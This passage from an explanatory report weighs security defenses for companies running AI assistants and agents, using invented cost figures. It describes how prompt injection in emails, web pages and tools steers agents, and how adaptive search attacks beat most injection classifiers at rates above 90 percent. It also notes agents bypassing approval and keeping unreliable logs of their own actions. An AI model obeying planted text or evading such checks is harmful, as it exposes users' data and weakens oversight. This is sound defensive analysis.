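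| Tools and skills | People and agents that install them | High for hostile code, uneven for hostile text | Several criminal campaigns, but uncertain numbers of victims | Medium |
| Email and documents that steer an assistant | Any mailbox or shared drive an assistant reads | Low per attempt on the strongest models, higher with persistence | Many demonstrations and a few criminal attempts, but no confirmed large theft | Low |
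| Web pages that steer an agent | Every page an agent opens | Low on the strongest browser agents, higher on weaker models | Some hostile pages, but few if any confirmed victims | Low to medium |
| Model files and poisoned training data | Anyone who loads or trains on them | High for code in a model file, unproven for a foothold through poisoned data | Some malicious model files; no known foothold through poisoned data | Medium for files, low for training data |

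## Setting defensive priorities

When a company decides which routes to spend money defending, it has to consider more than how likely attackers are to use each one. A rare attack can cost far more than a common one, and some attacks are much cheaper to prevent than others. One way to combine likelihood and loss is to estimate the expected yearly loss from each route, f × l, where f is the number of successful entries the company expects in a year and l is the average loss from one. If f is 0.2, the company expects a successful entry every five years.

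A measure that prevents a share r of that loss and costs k a year saves

r × f × l / k

for every dollar spent. A return below 1 means that the measure costs more than it saves on average. The company should rank measures by this return instead of starting with the route that causes the largest loss, because that route may be expensive to defend.

### An example with invented figures

All the figures in the next two tables are invented, including the effects of the measures.

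| Route | Successful entries a year | Loss from each | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages and tools | 0.20 | $400,000 | $80,000 |
| Servers and credentials | 0.15 | $600,000 | $90,000 |
| Email and documents | 0.05 | $500,000 | $25,000 |
| Web pages | 0.05 | $200,000 | $10,000 |

The company is considering four measures. "Agent limits" means tighter permissions for agents and restrictions on outgoing traffic.

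| Measure | Effect | Yearly cost | Loss avoided | Return per dollar | Return if document attacks succeed three times as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting periods and approved tools | Halves losses from packages and tools | $15,000 | $40,000 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Patching and key control | Halves losses from servers and credentials | $30,000 | $45,000 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Agent limits | Cuts losses on all other routes by 40% | $35,000 | $46,000 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
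| Injection filters | Halves losses from documents and web pages | $20,000 | $17,500 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

Attacks through servers and credentials cause the largest expected loss, but waiting periods and approved tools have the best return because they cost little. Injection filters have the lowest return and cost slightly more than the losses they prevent.

The last column changes only the frequency of successful document attacks, from 0.05 to 0.15 a year. This moves filters up to second place and patching down to last, although nothing about servers has changed. Filters would pay for themselves at a frequency of 0.06 and match patching at 0.10. The order therefore depends on the least certain number in the example. No company can estimate this frequency precisely enough to tell these values apart, and poor detection could plausibly make attacks through an assistant look ten times rarer than they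 are.

Each return also applies only if the company takes no other measure. If waiting periods had already halved the losses from packages and tools, agent limits would save $30,000 instead of $46,000, and their return would fall from 1.3 to about 0.9. A company should therefore recalculate the remaining returns after choosing each measure.

Funding defenses in the wrong order doesn't always cost much. With a budget of $50,000, the best choice under the original figures is waiting periods plus patching, which save $85,000. If document attacks succeed three times as often, the best choice is waiting periods plus agent limits, which save $90,000. A company that kept to the first plan would lose only $5,000 a year.

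An average also doesn't show how large the worst loss could be. A loss of $5 million once in a hundred years and a loss of $50,000 every year have the same expected annual cost, but the first could bankrupt a company of three hundred people. Such a company should spend more on preventing the largest losses than the expected returns alone would justify, or insure against them.

### Permissions and outgoing traffic

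Limits on what an agent can do reduce the damage after a model has followed a planted instruction or a hostile package has started to run. In the example, they don't reduce losses from attacks through servers and credentials, because an attacker who signs in as an administrator doesn't need the agent.

Least privilege means giving each agent only the access its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies, describes a hypothetical company that does the opposite. To avoid delays, the company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker later compromises a minor tool the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the actions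 are recorded as those of a trusted agent.

A stricter version ties an agent's permissions to what it is reading. While a model processes text from an outsider, it should have no more privileges than that outsider. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, credits the idea to an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. The example company's assistant could still summarise a stranger's email, but while doing so it could not search the shared drive, because the stranger has no access to it.

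The evidence for least privilege comes from individual incidents. For example, the Perplexity attacker could not use Bedrock with the stolen credentials, and UNC6426 became an administrator through an overly broad deployment role. These cases support the measure, but they don't give a basis for a percentage to replace the invented 40 percent. Applying least privilege mostly takes staff time, to work out what each agent needs and to deal with tasks that fail because a permission is missing.

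Limits on outgoing traffic aim to stop stolen data from leaving. The simplest is a list of approved domains, which works badly when an attacker can use one of them. EchoLeak sent data through an approved Microsoft service, and the QUIETVAULT malware uploaded credentials to GitHub, which few software companies could block. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email, where a planted instruction can make it put confidential data in a plausible message. A list of approved recipients or repositories therefore protects better than a list of domains, though someone has to keep it up to date.

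A sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, restricts what an agent can reach on the machine. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes two versions. OpenClaw can run each session's tool calls in a separate container, but only if the user turns this on, and the boundary isn't perfect, according to its documentation. A tool called nono has the operating system block access to sensitive locations and keeps credentials out of the agent's memory. The model can't override these restrictions. Nono is better suited to work on a developer's machine than to long-running agents on a remote server.

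### The cost of asking a person

Human approval can stop a harmful action no matter which planted text caused it, as long as the person notices the problem. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise requiring approval where an error would have serious consequences, such as for connections to outside networks, system resets and the deletion of important records. They add that the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval. If the agent made that decision, planted text could cause it to act without asking for approval.

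Approval is expensive if agents request it often. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of the example company's three hundred employees approves ten actions a day and spends ten seconds on each. Together, these approvals take more than eight hours of work a day. At $50 an hour and 220 working days a year, they cost about $92,000, twice what all the agent limits in the example save. One approval per employee per day would cost about $9,000.

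Frequent approval requests may also weaken the protection, because people get used to agreeing. Meta notes that its own recommended design can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. The example company should therefore require approval for only a few actions, such as sending a file to a new recipient.

Once an attack is under way, waiting for human approval can give the attacker time to steal data. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports on a draft by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, which drew on a private briefing with more than 800 security chiefs. The draft lists approval chains that still need human sign-off among defenders' hardest problems, since an automated intrusion can go from foothold to data theft in minutes. A company can decide in advance that its security team, or an automatic rule, may suspend an agent or cancel its keys without further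 approval. That decision is easier for an email assistant, which can be suspended for an hour with little disruption, than for a customer-facing system.

### Designs that limit what untrusted text can do

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns these ideas into a design test for agents. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must be supervised, for example through human approval. The rule builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta" but broadens the third property, because an agent can do serious damage by deleting files even if it sends nothing out.

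The table applies Meta's examples to the company in this comparison.

| Agent | What it keeps | What the company restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | Strangers' messages and private mail | It sends only to trusted recipients or after approval |
| Browsing agent | Any website and the ability to fill in forms | It has no saved logins and little private information |
| Coding agents | Internal systems and the ability to change them | They read only material from authors the company trusts |

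The restriction on coding agents is the hardest to accept, since much of their usefulness comes from reading public documentation and bug reports. Meta allows an agent to switch its access during a session if it doesn't switch back. A coding agent could research a problem on the web without access to internal code, then lose its outside connection and start work on the code. It would still carry over whatever it had read, so a planted instruction could lead it to damage the code, but it could not send the code to the attacker during that session.

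Meta says the rule deterministically reduces the severity of the risk, meaning that the protection doesn't depend on how the model responds to an attack. Withholding a permission does protect in this way, but Meta's examples are hypothetical and it reports no test of the rule. The rule also addresses only attacks that steer a model. A hostile package that runs on a developer's laptop can use the developer's permissions without going through the agent.

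CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, lets an agent combine all three properties under closer control. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send Anna the contract she requested in her last email. One model receives only this request and writes a short program that finds Anna's last email, extracts the name of the contract, finds that file and sends it to Anna. A second model reads the email but has no tools and can only return the name. An interpreter runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against the company's rules before making it.

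An instruction in Anna's email to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger can't add a step to the program, because the first model wrote the program without reading the email. But the email can still influence the data the program uses. It could name a confidential salary list instead of a contract, and the program would look for that file. The company therefore needs a rule that salary lists may not go to outsiders. The interpreter can apply this rule to an individual message, whereas a sandbox can only allow or forbid sending email in general.

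The main drawback is that someone has to write these rules for every tool and keep them correct. The approach also suits some tasks poorly. If an employee asks the assistant to do whatever a customer's email requests, the steps depend on the email, so no model can write the program without reading it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also notes that the programs use a restricted form of Python, and some of its features make it difficult to prove in advance where information can flow.

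### Filters against attackers who adapt

Unlike these designs, a filter or better training is meant to keep the model from following the instruction at all. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users try to get round a model's own restrictions. The original tests of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. The researchers, several from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, suspected that those tests had used fixed lists of attacks or weak automated attacks.

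The researchers' own attacks adapt to the defence. In the search method, a language model proposes several versions of a planted text. A program tries them, scores how close each came to succeeding, keeps the best and has the model write variations. It repeats this until one works or the budget runs out. Another method trains the attacking model on the scores. The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 people tried to beat the defences by hand.

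| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Mark which text to trust, or repeat the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Separate classifiers that look for injections | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Another separate classifier | 71% |
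| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for repeated tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

A benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1 percent for the first row and 2 percent for MetaSecAlign. Many of the successful texts contained nothing obviously hostile. Some presented the harmful action as company policy or as a step the user's task required, like the false prerequisites on ClawHub. A classifier that blocked such texts would also block a lot of genuine office email.

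These percentages don't predict how often an ordinary planted email will succeed. The researchers wanted to find out whether an attacker could beat each defence, not how much effort that would take, so they gave the attacks plenty of computing power and, against the classifiers, access to the detector's confidence score. Each success also came after a search with many attempts, so these rates can't be compared with Anthropic's single-attempt figures. The underlying models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also now old.

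Even so, a shortage of feedback may not protect a company for long. The human participants had only limited information about the target system, yet they collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69 percent. In the second phase of Abdelnabi and colleagues' email contest, by contrast, nobody beat the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini. The two contests used different tasks and defences, so the results may not conflict. Nasr and colleagues, however, found that combining several detectors failed to stop their own attacks.

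Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they block unsophisticated attacks and are fairly easy to install. Most planted instructions on today's web are unsophisticated. A filter's alerts also have some value. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack on the target system, so failed tool calls may reveal the attack before it works.

The value of a filter therefore depends on who is attacking. Suppose it stops 90 percent of crude attacks and 10 percent of adapted ones. It would halve the losses, as the example assumed, only if crude attacks caused half of them. If crude attacks caused a quarter, it would prevent 30 percent, and the return on filters would fall from 0.9 to about 0.5. These are shares of losses rather than of attacks, and adapted attacks on valuable targets probably account for a larger share of losses than of attacks.

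### Frequency against severity

Security specialists disagree about whether defenders should start with the attacks that investigators see most often. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) argues for established practice: companies should know what software they run and patch it, because exploited flaws are the most common way in. Attackers abused credentials at some stage in 39 percent of Verizon's breaches, three times the share that began with stolen credentials. In 83 percent of incidents where attackers gained wider permissions, they did so without exploiting a flaw.

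The last two figures strengthen this case because controls on accounts also limit an attacker who arrived through a package or a planted document and then looks for passwords. The invented example left out this effect. The return on patching and key control would rise from 1.5 to 1.9 if they prevented even 10 percent of the losses on the other routes. The Center for Internet Security publishes the controls it recommends, so it has an interest here. Tenable notes that the number of known exploited flaws that companies had to patch rose by nearly 50 percent in 2025, which makes patching more expensive.

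The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, ranks the risks differently. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP's August 2026 list for applications built on language models is its third to put prompt injection first. According to Cyber Security News, OWASP collected 7,714 AI-related incidents, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. The incidents counted for about a quarter of the ranking, and practitioners' votes counted for the rest.

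According to ReversingLabs, the data gets a quarter of the weight because that is enough to move a risk noticeably up or down when opinion and evidence are far apart, but not enough for imperfect data to rewrite the list. Advait Patel, a security engineer who leads another OWASP project, says the votes reflect what practitioners worry about, while incidents show what has caused harm. He thinks prompt injection has few clear public incidents partly because so many people are working on it, not because the risk has gone away.

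Those who share OWASP's concern can argue that past rates are a poor guide to agents that companies have only just installed. The history of SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command, supports this argument. David C recalls that researchers described the attack in the 1990s but it peaked only around 2010, when many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. Anyone who had judged the danger by early breach counts would have badly underestimated it. He fears prompt injection will follow the same pattern and expects it to be harder to fix.

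But a demonstrated attack doesn't always become common, and criminals have so far made little use of this one. Practitioners' votes are also weak evidence of future harm, since the same conference talks and vendor reports may have influenced many of them.

The two rankings conflict less than they seem to. OWASP ranks only the risks of applications built on language models, so ordinary unpatched servers and stolen passwords have no separate entries on its list. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists excessive agency (an application can do more than it should) third and supply-chain risks fourth. Defenses prioritized by OWASP's ranking would therefore also put agent limits and approved tools near the top.

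The remaining disagreement is about how often attacks will come through text that agents read. In the invented example, a company that puts this frequency near 0.05 for documents should buy patching before filters, while an estimate above 0.10 would reverse the order. A company can reduce its uncertainty by logging what its assistants retrieve and testing them with harmless planted emails, though these tests measure only how often an attack would succeed, not how often one will arrive.

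Priorities also depend on which measures can wait. A company can add a filter within weeks if attacks become more common, but taking away an agent's permissions is much harder once employees have built their work around them. Even a company that expects few attacks therefore has reason to settle an agent's permissions before it goes into use, and to spend the rest of the early budget on patching and account security.

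### Official guidance

Government agencies have mostly advised companies both to limit what an AI system can do and to try to keep hostile text out. The NCSC's David C gives priority to limits that don't depend on a language model. He considers it helpful to mark outside text, but warns against lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. He also warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection completely. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if a company can't tolerate the remaining risk.

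The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including the NCSC and CISA, are more restrictive, advising companies to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive information. Followed literally, this would rule out the example company's email assistant. Their other recommendations are less restrictive and include using temporary credentials for important actions, keeping lists of approved tools and versions, and preventing agents from writing to their own logs. The agencies also want companies to treat AI security as part of their existing security work.

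In November 2026, CISA issued advice on defending against attackers who use AI agents, after responding to numerous such incidents in American government agencies and critical infrastructure. According to Help Net Security, the main points are to expose less to the internet, patch software, use multifactor authentication that resists phishing, limit permissions, and divide networks so that an intruder can't move freely. All of these measures would also help against human attackers who don't use AI.

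The US standards agency NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions planned for assistants, single agents and groups of agents. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026) shows that the project was still developing these in October 2026. (An executive order in September had told American agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

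NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published a guide to AI incidents the same month, but it is mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, objects that the guide treats actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, so they fall outside its definition of a control incident. The example company would need its own plan for an assistant steered by prompt injection. The executive recommends that each system an agent uses keep its own log of the agent's actions, because the agent's account may be wrong.

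The agencies don't report how much any of these measures reduces losses or what it costs. A company can use their advice to work out what to consider, but not how to divide a limited budget.

### Priorities for different companies

The right order of measures depends on which systems a company runs. The next table applies the invented figures to three simpler companies. In this example, stolen accounts and keys cause $30,000 of the $90,000 loss from servers and credentials, and each company has only the losses listed in its column heading. Each figure is the yearly saving from one measure taken alone, so it is also the most the company could spend on that measure each year and still break even.

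| Measure | Email assistant only (accounts $30,000; documents $25,000) | Coding agents only (packages and tools $80,000; keys $30,000; web pages $10,000) | Model host (servers and credentials $90,000; packages $20,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting periods and approved tools | $0 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Patching and key control | $15,000 | $15,000 | $45,000 |
| Agent limits | $10,000 | $36,000 | $8,000 |
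| Injection filters | $12,500 | $5,000 | $0 |

The company with only an email assistant should protect its employees' accounts first. Multifactor authentication costs little for a small staff and helps against the phone and email deception that starts many cloud intrusions. The vendor controls most of what the assistant can do, so the company can best limit it when choosing the product. If the vendor lets customers require approval for messages to new recipients, such agent limits may cost almost nothing and should come before a separate filter.

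For a team with coding agents, the first priority is waiting periods and approved tools, and the second is a sandbox without cloud keys. These defenses overlap, so once waiting periods have halved the losses from packages and tools, limiting the agents with a sandbox would save $20,000 instead of $36,000. The team should still want both, because a waiting period doesn't protect against a hostile tool that nobody has reported.

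The company hosting the model should first close public access to its servers, then patch them and replace old keys. The table shows no savings from filters because the model in this example has no tools, so an instruction planted in a customer's document could cause a wrong answer but could not give an attacker a foothold. Letting the model look up customer records would change that, so the company should repeat the calculation before connecting the first tool.

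### When attackers change routes

Closing a route saves less than the table suggests if the attackers get in another way. In the main example, waiting periods and approved tools prevent 0.10 successful entries a year. If 30 percent of those attackers succeeded with a planted document instead, the company would lose another $15,000 a year through documents, and the return on the measure would fall from 2.7 to 1.7. If 80 percent did, the measure would save nothing.

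As in Böhme and Moore's model, attackers who have chosen a particular company will try its other routes when one is blocked, while mass attackers will usually look for other victims. Limits on what an agent can do keep more of their value when attackers switch routes than defences that cover only one route, because they restrict an attacker who arrives through a document as well as one who arrives through a package.

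AI agents make switching easier for attackers. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues in Help Net Security's report that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only automated scans. Attackers can now use agents to examine an ordinary company's old programming interfaces, forgotten subdomains and code history. The Perplexity attacker's agents worked this way.

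Roth recommends removing components instead of guarding them. He would remove every plugin, dependency, long-lived key and vendor connection unless someone can justify keeping it. This suits the expected-loss method well, because deleting an unused server takes almost no effort and leaves attackers no variant of that route to try later. He adds that removal doesn't replace basics such as patching, multifactor authentication and offline backups.

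A company can also try to detect the switch. The attack frameworks in CISA's warning currently favour speed over stealth, so Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre expects them to touch decoys. The example company could leave one fake cloud key in a private repository and another in the shared drive. No employee or program has a reason to use either key, so any attempt to use one is a reliable sign that someone has got in, and the key they tried shows where they have been looking. The Cloud Security Alliance's draft warns that such decoys will have to change as the attackers' tools improve.
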